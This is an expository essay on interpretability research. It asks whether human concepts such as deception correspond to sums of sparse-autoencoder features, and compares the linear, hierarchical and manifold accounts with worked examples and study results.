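# Are human concepts sums of the features inside AI models? Linear, hierarchical and manifold accounts

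## Concepts, learned features and three meanings of "sum"

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, mostly by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Each step produces thousands of these numbers, and each means little on its own, so much of the field breaks them down into learned features, which are recurring patterns that a second, much smaller network extracts and that people then try to name. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention features from one commercial language model that their discoverers describe as responding to code vulnerabilities, deception and power-seeking.

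However, "deception" is a human category, and the method that extracted the features did not use it. A human concept might correspond to one learned feature, to a sum of several, or to neither. Anyone who hopes to catch a model deceiving its users by monitoring its internal state needs to know which, because that determines what to monitor. The answer also depends partly on what "sum" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

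### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Image models compute similar lists for patches of a picture. An activation with 512 entries is a point, or vector, in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. The dot product, written d·x, measures how far an activation x points along a direction d. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

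A neuron is a single position in the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word only for layers whose design singles out individual positions, for instance by applying a function to each number separately. In other layers, one could change the axes and reverse the change in the next layer's weights, and the network would behave identically, so no axis is special.

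*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) distinguishes local representation, in which each neuron stands for one concept, from distributed representation, in which every neuron helps encode many concepts. Local representation would make models much easier to interpret, and some neurons do look local, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are the main reason researchers turned from single neurons to directions, which can involve all of the neurons.

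### Reading a concept, and changing behaviour

Suppose someone wants to know whether activations carry the information that a sentence is about dogs. They collect sentences, label each by hand, record the activations and fit a linear probe. This is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a direction in activation space.

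A common score for such detectors is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, if three dog sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two other sentences score 0.6 and 0.1, the dog sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but anyone who wants to use a detector still has to find a threshold that works.

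A good probe shows that the information is present, but Shi and colleagues note that even networks with random weights make a broad range of properties linearly readable, so a probe may pick up something that the trained network never uses. Testing for use requires an intervention such as steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a popular method. Researchers take multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and make two copies of each, one followed by the answer that exhibits the behaviour and the other by the answer that does not. They subtract the model's activation on the second copy from its activation on the first, and average the differences over all the questions. Adding the resulting steering vector to the activations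 should make the behaviour more frequent.

### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of ordinary language surely needs more distinctions than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it too.

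Shi and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. Three vectors of length one, each representing a feature, lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If one feature is active with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. ReLU, an operation common in neural networks, replaces the negative readings with zero. This leaves only the active feature, so two dimensions can represent three features without error when one is active at a time. But if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

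So the arrangement depends on sparsity: each feature is usually absent. To use Bau's example, most photographs contain no dog's head. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were active most of the time, the trained networks represented only the most important ones, one per dimension. With sparse features, they used overlapping directions to represent more features than they had dimensions. These were toy networks with known features, and no one has such a list for a real language model.

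### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method for finding the list is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few members of a large learned dictionary, according to the formula

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here x is the activation, and the vector b is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length one. The number zᵢ, which is zero or positive, is how strongly feature i is active on this input. The sum runs over all the features in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 most closely.

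The SAE's encoder computes the strengths. For each feature, it subtracts b from the activation, takes the dot product with a learned reading vector, adds an offset and applies ReLU. The decoder then multiplies each dᵢ by its zᵢ and adds everything up. Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce both the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction and a sparsity penalty, which in the original design is a constant times the sum of the zᵢ. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Some pressure toward sparsity is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can normally rebuild an activation in infinitely many ways.

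Mathematicians have stronger methods for finding sparse sums, but Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because it is weak. A stronger search might recover features that the model itself has no way to read. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Some researchers call the entries "latents", which leaves open whether they are the model's own features.

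### Concepts and features have different origins

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as its extension, the set of examples to which it applies. "Dog" is then the set of inputs that people label as dogs. Philosophers may find this definition crude, but it lets us compare a concept with a learned feature, which also picks out a set, the inputs on which its strength is above zero.

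Matching concepts with features can give different results depending on which you start from. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which three features are active on tigers, and one of them is also active on cars. A search for features that match the concept "tiger" finds all three, but a search for a concept that matches the feature also active on cars finds "tiger or car". That feature may combine unrelated things, or it may track a property for which people have no word. Zhang and colleagues cite recent arguments that apparently polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern.

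Human labels determine which examples a concept covers, whereas a feature is produced by training and named afterwards. *AlignSAE* (2025) points out that ordinary SAE training uses no labels, so nothing in it pushes features to match human concepts, and proposes a further round of training with labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how features are usually named. A language model receives samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other samples, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. A feature called "deception" is thus one for which "deception" was a reasonably good summary of some examples. The concept changes if annotators change their minds about white lies, and the feature changes if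 someone retrains the dictionary, but neither change affects the other.

### Three claims about sums

The statement that concepts are sums of features can mean any of the following.

(a) An activation is a sum of features.

(b) A concept's direction is a weighted sum of feature directions.

(c) One can read a concept's presence from a weighted sum of feature activations, that is, of the strengths zᵢ.

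Claim (a) is the SAE formula taken as a statement about the network, and it doesn't mention human concepts. Claim (b) concerns fixed vectors, one for the concept and one for each feature. Claim (c) concerns a score that varies from input to input. None of these claims can safely be inferred from another, though people easily move between them.

Activations can be exact sums of features even when no weighted sum of those features' strengths can detect a given concept. In an invented example, feature 1 has strength 1 when a speaker says that the door is locked, feature 2 has strength 1 when the speaker believes that it is, and every activation is exactly a sum of the two. The concept is a mismatch between statement and belief, so it applies when exactly one feature is active. A detector using a weighted sum with threshold t would need weights w₁ > t and w₂ > t to detect both kinds of mismatch,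 and t ≥ 0 to avoid firing when neither feature is active. But then w₁ + w₂ > t, so the detector also fires on an honest speaker who says and believes that the door is locked. A weighted sum would work with a different dictionary that had a separate feature for the case in which both hold, if the first two features were inactive in that case.

The strengths can also be used to detect a concept that has no direction. Shi and colleagues analyse a layer with a single number, which one feature pushes to +1 and another to −1. Suppose the concept is "either feature is present", ignoring the rare inputs that have both. Positive cases then lie at +1 and −1, and negative cases at 0. If the two features are equally common, a linear probe on the raw number has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. A ReLU encoder splits the number into two strengths, z₁ and z₂, whose sum separates the cases perfectly.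 A weighted sum of feature activations is linear in the features but not in the layer's activation.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, which is claim (a), from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe recover each feature's value from the activation and is close to claim (c). They prove that if at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly in proportion to k when any method of reading is allowed, but nearly with the square of k when only linear probes are allowed. Ten times as many simultaneous features then require roughly a hundred times the width instead of ten times. A layer can therefore represent features as a sum and still be too narrow for linear probes to read them all.

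Garg and colleagues also show that "the concept's direction" in claim (b) is ambiguous. Suppose the feature "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to an activation and the feature "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap, so a probe along (1, 0) reads 0.6 for "cat" when only "happy" is present. A probe along (1, −0.75) avoids this error because its dot product with the cat vector is 1 and with the happy vector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The best direction for reading a concept may therefore differ from the direction to add when steering towards it. A claim that a concept's direction is a sum should specify whether it refers to the reading direction or the steering direction.

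### When a sum of directions has content

Claim (b) has a more basic defect. A set of directions spans a space if weighted sums of them reach every vector in it. If a dictionary spans the space of activations, then the direction for deception is a weighted sum of feature directions, but so is any list of 512 random numbers. This is true by definition, so we learn nothing about the network from it. The sum is also not unique. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, 3,584 of the weights are in effect free, because the other 512 can be adjusted to give the same vector.

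Even in two dimensions, the same vector can be written as different sums of features. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, but it also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and mixtures such as d₃ + 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. The geometry doesn't determine whether the vector represents one feature or two. The sparsity penalty favours 2d₃ because its weight is 2, while the weights on d₁ and d₂ add up to 2.8, but this preference comes from the penalty. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that SAEs may go wrong in this way. If two features often occur together, a small dictionary can lower its penalty by using an entry for their combination, even if that means leaving out a rarer third feature.

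SAEs forbid negative weights, which makes the claim harder to satisfy, though less so than one might expect. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) took directions for human-labelled concepts in image models and tried to rebuild them from sparse, nonnegative sums of SAE directions. For one model, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a trained dictionary recovered 17 per cent of the concept directions, measured by squared length, while a random dictionary recovered 87 per cent. But when they used feature activations to predict the concept scores of individual images, the trained dictionary explained 71 per cent of the variance and the random one 32 per cent. The random dictionary therefore does better on claim (b) but worse on something close to claim (c), which is surely the better guide here.

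Describing a concept as a sum of directions is therefore informative only if the sum has few terms and those terms stay the same across contexts and affect what the model does.

Using few terms matters because it can make the sum unique. Two different sums of at most k terms can give the same vector only if some 2k or fewer of the directions involved are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. In a plane any three directions are dependent, so the example above becomes ambiguous once it allows two terms. In hundreds of dimensions, much larger sets of directions can be independent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. If activations are exact sums of at most K well-separated features, and the data are rich enough in every combination of them, then no other dictionary uses fewer terms per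 input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some inputs.

Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window and coins the word "sidewalktree". With the numbers above, let d₁ be sidewalk, d₂ tree and d₃ sidewalktree. The new word works well until the person has to describe a tree in a field. Without the word "tree", they need two terms, 1.25d₃ − 0.75d₁, which is a sidewalktree without the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in the same proportion, the data would give no reason to reject the odd word. Real data fall somewhere between these cases, so the theorem's assumptions need testing. Peng and colleagues fitted dictionaries of increasing size to two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.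 That is much more stability than we would expect from arbitrary sums, but it leaves the other 30 per cent unexplained.

Even a stable feature may be divisible into smaller ones. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Leask and others, who trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four active entries for each, so a feature that is one term in a short sum may itself be a short sum.

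If a concept's sum changes with context, the concept has several sums rather than one. Suppose a concept appeared as 2d₃ in news reports and as 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ in private letters, although the activation was the same vector in both. A detector that measured d₃ would find the concept in the reports but miss it in the letters. Different training data can cause a similar problem. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on five different datasets and found that between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched, depending on the pair. A concept made up of unmatched features would need a new sum for each dictionary.

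A feature can be clear to a human reader and have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that about 20 per cent of 65,536 features in an image model were above average in interpretability but below average in their influence on the output. A steering vector does change behaviour, but passing it through an SAE may not reveal which features it consists of. When Mayne and colleagues tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, four of the five most active features were the same as for a vector of zeros, because the encoder's offsets outweighed the input. In addition, 51 per cent of the features active on their prompts were more active where the behaviour was absent. The right weights for these features were negative, but an SAE can only give them a weight of zero.

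### The accounts to be compared

The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept is a single direction or a short, fixed sum of directions. In the hierarchical account, concepts form a tree, with "dog" above the breeds. Larger dictionaries should then replace a broad feature with narrower ones (splitting) or keep it from activating where a narrower one activates instead (absorption). In the manifold account, a concept such as the days of the week is a curved surface, and many features each cover a piece of it. In the most sceptical account, learned dictionaries use the wrong units, and no sum of their entries, however long, correctly describes a concept.

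## The view that concepts are directions or short sums of directions

The linear account began with arithmetic on words. In the early 2010s, researchers trained programs to represent each word as a vector, based on which words occur near it in text. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" seemed to be roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so a single direction could represent gender across different words.

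In 2022, Elhage and colleagues extended this idea from word vectors to the activations inside a network. They proposed two properties, decomposability and linearity. Decomposability means that we can describe an activation in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on one another. Linearity is claim (a) above, that an activation is a sum of feature directions. A feature can still be a complicated function of the text. For example, detecting sarcasm may take many non-linear steps, and only the last step, from the feature to the activation, has to be linear.

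Elhage and colleagues had three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a neuron that compares its input with a template naturally gives a larger output for a closer match. Second, a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas reading a non-linear code would take several. Third, a network that stores a feature as a direction can apply what it has learned about that feature in new contexts. These are arguments about efficiency, and Elhage and colleagues accept that a network with enough layers could write and read a non-linear code.

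### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, who co-wrote that work, later concluded that its definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In a 2024 note in *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, he keeps only the second. He defines a representation as linear if it meets two conditions. When two features are present, their vectors add ("composition as addition"), and when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction ("intensity as scaling").

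Some features with several dimensions pass both tests. Suppose an image model represents an object's colour in two dimensions, with the angle giving the hue and the length giving the vividness. Pale red is (0.2, 0), vivid red is (1, 0) and vivid green is (0, 1). Multiplying any of these vectors by a positive number changes only the vividness, and the model can add the result to a vector for the object's shape. Hue as a whole has no single direction, but each particular hue does, so someone who only wants to detect red can look for its direction. Olah describes such a feature as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, each a ray from the origin.

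He calls this linear for a practical reason. Most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights. The definition still excludes some representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that encodes token positions in concentric layers. If a longer vector means a different position rather than a more intense version of the same one, the representation fails the scaling test.

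Olah also considered a third test, close to the linear accessibility defined earlier, but wasn't sure it belonged in the definition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a similar test to separate linear superposition from non-linear superposition, in which only a non-linear decoder can recover a feature.

### The strong and weak versions

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The term's meaning varies among these papers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

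The survey's main distinction, taken from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, is between a strong version of the view, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and the survey lists several, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle need not violate Olah's definition, as the example of hue shows, so the same finding can refute the strong version as Smith states it without refuting Olah's.

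The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. Whenever someone finds a non-linear feature, a defender can reply that the claim only covers some features. Confirmed cases don't generalise easily either. One study of "gender" tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looks for a feature that responds to gender bias in sentences about nurses. Success in the first is little evidence for the second, and neither is much evidence about later models.

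### Three causal versions

In a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch recalled that he had quickly given up on deciding whether the hypothesis was true and had started trying to understand what it meant. The result was Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept as something one can change in isolation, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". (Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal".) A linear representation could then mean any of three things:

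- Subspace: the differences between the two words in each pair all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the probability of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Park and colleagues connect the three through the last step of a language model. The final layer produces an activation λ for the text so far, each word y in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(y), and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). It follows that

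log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the male–female differences all share a direction, that direction works as a probe for whether the next word will be female. Adding a vector v to λ changes the left-hand side by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). A good steering vector for gender therefore has a positive dot product with the male–female differences and a zero dot product with the differences for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French.

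The direction used to read a concept can differ from the one used to steer it, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier. The angles between concept directions also mean little by themselves, because training doesn't fix them. Applying an invertible linear map to all the word vectors and a compensating map to the activations keeps every probability the same but can change the angles. For example, a map that leaves (1, 0) in place but moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into 45 degrees.

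Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product turns each concept's reading direction into its steering direction. They estimate it as aᵀC⁻¹b, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This estimate assumes, for example, that learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French tells you almost nothing about whether it is male or female. Even with this assumption, a range of inner products would qualify, and their only basis for choosing among them is simplicity.

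They tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did, even when they estimated that direction without the pair being tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A French–Spanish direction computed from word pairs also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. To test steering, they used prompts such as "Long live the", which the model would normally complete with "king". When they added the male–female vector at a scale of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five.

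The steering result is less independent of the first result than it looks. By the formula above, steering changes the log ratio for a word pair by the scale times that pair's alignment with the concept direction, and the first experiment already measured that alignment.

The proofs cover only the last layer because they depend on the model turning λ into probabilities by taking dot products with the word vectors. An activation halfway through the network still has to pass through many non-linear operations, so adding a vector there can have a different effect on each input. Lee and colleagues point out that the same restriction applies to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which gives theoretical reasons why training a model to predict the next word should promote linear structure. Yet in experiments, the clearest linear structure tends to appear in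 the middle of the network. In one study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### The Othello result

The best-known evidence from the middle of a network comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, flipping any of the opponent's discs that they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained only on lists of moves such as "A4" to predict a legal next move. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board, but a non-linear probe could recover the position of the discs from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, so the model's representation of the board looked like a counterexample to the linear account.

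In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same eight-layer model but relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the likeliest state of each square) | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
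| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A disc is therefore black if "mine" and "odd move" are both true or both false. No weighted sum of the two can detect this, just as none could detect a mismatch between what a speaker says and believes in the earlier example, so a probe must be non-linear to work out from them whether a disc is black.

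Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for one square to the activations at each layer and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An earlier, more complicated method, which edited the activations through a non-linear probe, left 0.12. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

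Other researchers have found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports between 90.8 and 99.5 per cent accuracy with the new labels, and some success even in a model with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board. In the second half of the game, though, the original model often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the full board. It may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares.

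### Linear under which description?

The same model, playing the same games, thus represents "mine" linearly but has no good linear representation of "black". Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that linearity depends on what you count as the features. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

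This makes it too easy to rescue the hypothesis, since one can always look for another description after a linear probe fails. I think the Othello case escapes this objection because the new description also led to simple interventions that worked. Lee and colleagues propose a more general safeguard that makes it possible to disprove a claim about one feature. For each claim, researchers should specify the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error. They should also specify whether the claim concerns formation, which probes test, or use, which interventions test.

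### Features labelled deception, sycophancy and harm

Because Othello has a known board, researchers can guess the right labels. For ordinary language, the main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which need no labels during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the features found in a middle layer include ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities, gender bias, sycophancy, deception and harmful behaviour. Strengthening the bridge feature steered the model towards writing about the bridge. This is good evidence that some directions in the middle of a large model are interpretable and affect what the model writes.

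It's weaker evidence that each of these concepts is a single direction. The passage that Willison quotes in his note on *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists three features related to sycophancy, one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. Detecting sycophancy in general would presumably require combining several features and leaving out the sarcastic one.

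The Anthropic team studied this problem in the same *Circuits Updates*. They distinguish specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Reading the texts on which a feature is active, as people do to name it, shows its specificity but not its sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the team had a language model rate 160,000 short texts for their relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the corresponding feature was active on the relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test. They conclude that the loose labels don't describe the features perfectly, and report some evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic. That fits the idea of a concept as a short sum, although they were unsure whether it explains all the gaps between labels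 and features.

### Is there enough room?

Another worry is that a model may have far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Olah notes that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guesses that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary.

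The mathematics suggests that this is less of a problem than it seems. Garg and colleagues, whose distinction between storing and reading features came up earlier, also work out how the required number of dimensions d depends on the total number of features m. Suppose that at most k features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and that we want to read any feature with an error below ε. It's enough if the directions of any two features have a dot product smaller than ε/k, because the k active features can then disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition once d is around

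k² log(m) / ε²

up to a constant. The total number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion would therefore require about 28 per cent more dimensions. The factor of k² is close to the minimum that linear probes allow, as noted earlier, and adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't substantially lower it.

Even with enough room for all the features, a network may not be able to use each one separately, because each neuron in the next layer acts as one probe and there are far fewer neurons than features. Training also won't necessarily fill the available space. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which every feature is equally important. Depending on the width of the network and the properties of the data, the best solution may represent all the features or only some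 of them. Any features it leaves out have vectors of length zero or close to it.

### Where linear structure fails to appear

The original word analogies were unrepresentative. Lee and colleagues cite an accuracy of 75 per cent on the early analogy tests for GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4 per cent on the standard test but 28.5 per cent on a new test with 40 kinds of relation. More than half of the standard test's questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals, which are easy. With another type of word vector, the researchers got 77 per cent of the capitals right, but only 25 per cent of the male–female pairs, 3 per cent of the part–whole pairs and none of the pairs of animals and their shelters.

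Park and colleagues' success on 26 of 27 concepts, some of which come from the same set of relations, may reflect an easier test. They asked whether word pairs line up better than random pairs do, whereas an analogy counts as solved only if the right word is the nearest of some 300,000. A shared direction can be real and still account for too little of the difference between two words to pick out the answer. The part–whole relation does badly on both tests.

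Linear structure may depend on how often a model encounters something. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a single linear function, consisting of a matrix and an offset, can turn the model's activation for the subject into its activation for the object. The simplest such function adds a fixed vector, as in the word analogies. How well a linear function works for a relation correlates strongly with how often the relation's subjects and objects occur together in the training data. It works for countries and capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier researchers had seen the same contrast even though models had learned both relations well. So a model can store and use a fact without this kind of linear structure. No one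 has yet shown whether frequency is the cause.

Park and colleagues found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product respects meaning. The third objection, from the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, is that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all random pairs look orthogonal.

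The pairs that are not orthogonal might be more informative. In Park and colleagues' results, they cluster by meaning, with verb forms in one group and languages in another. But part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The step from "walking" to "walked" equals the step from "walk" to "walked" minus the step from "walk" to "walking", so the three directions can't all be orthogonal.

Concepts don't have to be orthogonal to be stored linearly, as the overlapping vectors for "cat" and "happy" showed. Garg and colleagues even construct examples in which the directions of different features are almost parallel, yet linear probes can still read every feature accurately.

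## The view that concepts form hierarchies

Most of the concepts in the previous section came in pairs of alternatives, such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, but it includes narrower concepts such as "mammal", which in turn includes "dog". According to the hierarchical account, a network's representation of a concept reflects its place in this tree of concepts. The vector for "dog" would consist of a part that all animals share, a refinement for mammals and a further refinement for dogs.

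The hierarchical account still uses a short sum of directions, so it is a special case of the linear one. But the terms in the sum depend on one another, since nothing can be a dog without being an animal. This dependence causes problems for sparse autoencoders even if every feature is a direction.

### A parent and its refinements

Park and colleagues extended their theory of the last layer to hierarchies. They identify each concept with a set of words, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding a vector for "animal" to steer a model should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, which means "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. With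 a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. The shared value for animal words gives the vector a natural length, which a direction alone lacks, so it becomes meaningful to add concepts together.

They then prove that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal", under the causal inner product described earlier. As an invented example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0) and the step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, −1, 1). Both steps are orthogonal to "animal". The vector for "mammal" is not, because it includes the vector for "animal". "Mammal" and "bird" both have a dot product of 4 with "animal", so a reading along the "animal" vector detects them equally well. A further step from "mammal" to "dog" would be orthogonal to both "animal" and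 the step from "animal" to "mammal".

Under the theory, the vectors for k sibling categories also form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) if one condition holds. Park and colleagues require that, for every way of dividing probability among the siblings, some activation makes the model divide it that way. In a simplex, no sibling's vector is a weighted average of the others.

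To test this, they used the language model Gemma-2B and WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words, then measured the remaining words along that vector. If the theory is right, words that belong to the concept should score 1 on this scale and other words should score 0. For most of the noun concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words also fell close to 0.

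### Would made-up categories pass?

That result shows that the vectors exist, but the claim about hierarchy depends on the right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the post that found near-orthogonality almost everywhere, repeated the analysis with categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and again with random word vectors from an untrained model. Both tests produced much the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories.

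High dimension is part of the reason, but the post also has an example with only six dimensions. It uses six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length one. The tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". By Park and colleagues' rule, the vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c. (The post uses their sum, which is three times too long.) Its dot products with "lant" and with itself are both 1/3, so the difference between the two vectors is orthogonal to "blegg". This happens even though the categories are meaningless, because the child's words are also among the parent's. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be orthogonal, but the relation still holds approximately.

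Kiho Park replied in a comment that the first version of the paper had lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. If the parent is a random concept, the right angle disappears. This is expected, because for two orthogonal vectors of equal length, the step from one to the other makes an angle of 135 degrees with the first. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Shuffling the words while keeping the sets nested did produce right angles, as the "blegg" example suggests it should. But when Park estimated parent and child from separate groups of words, with no training words in common, the right angles remained only for the real words.

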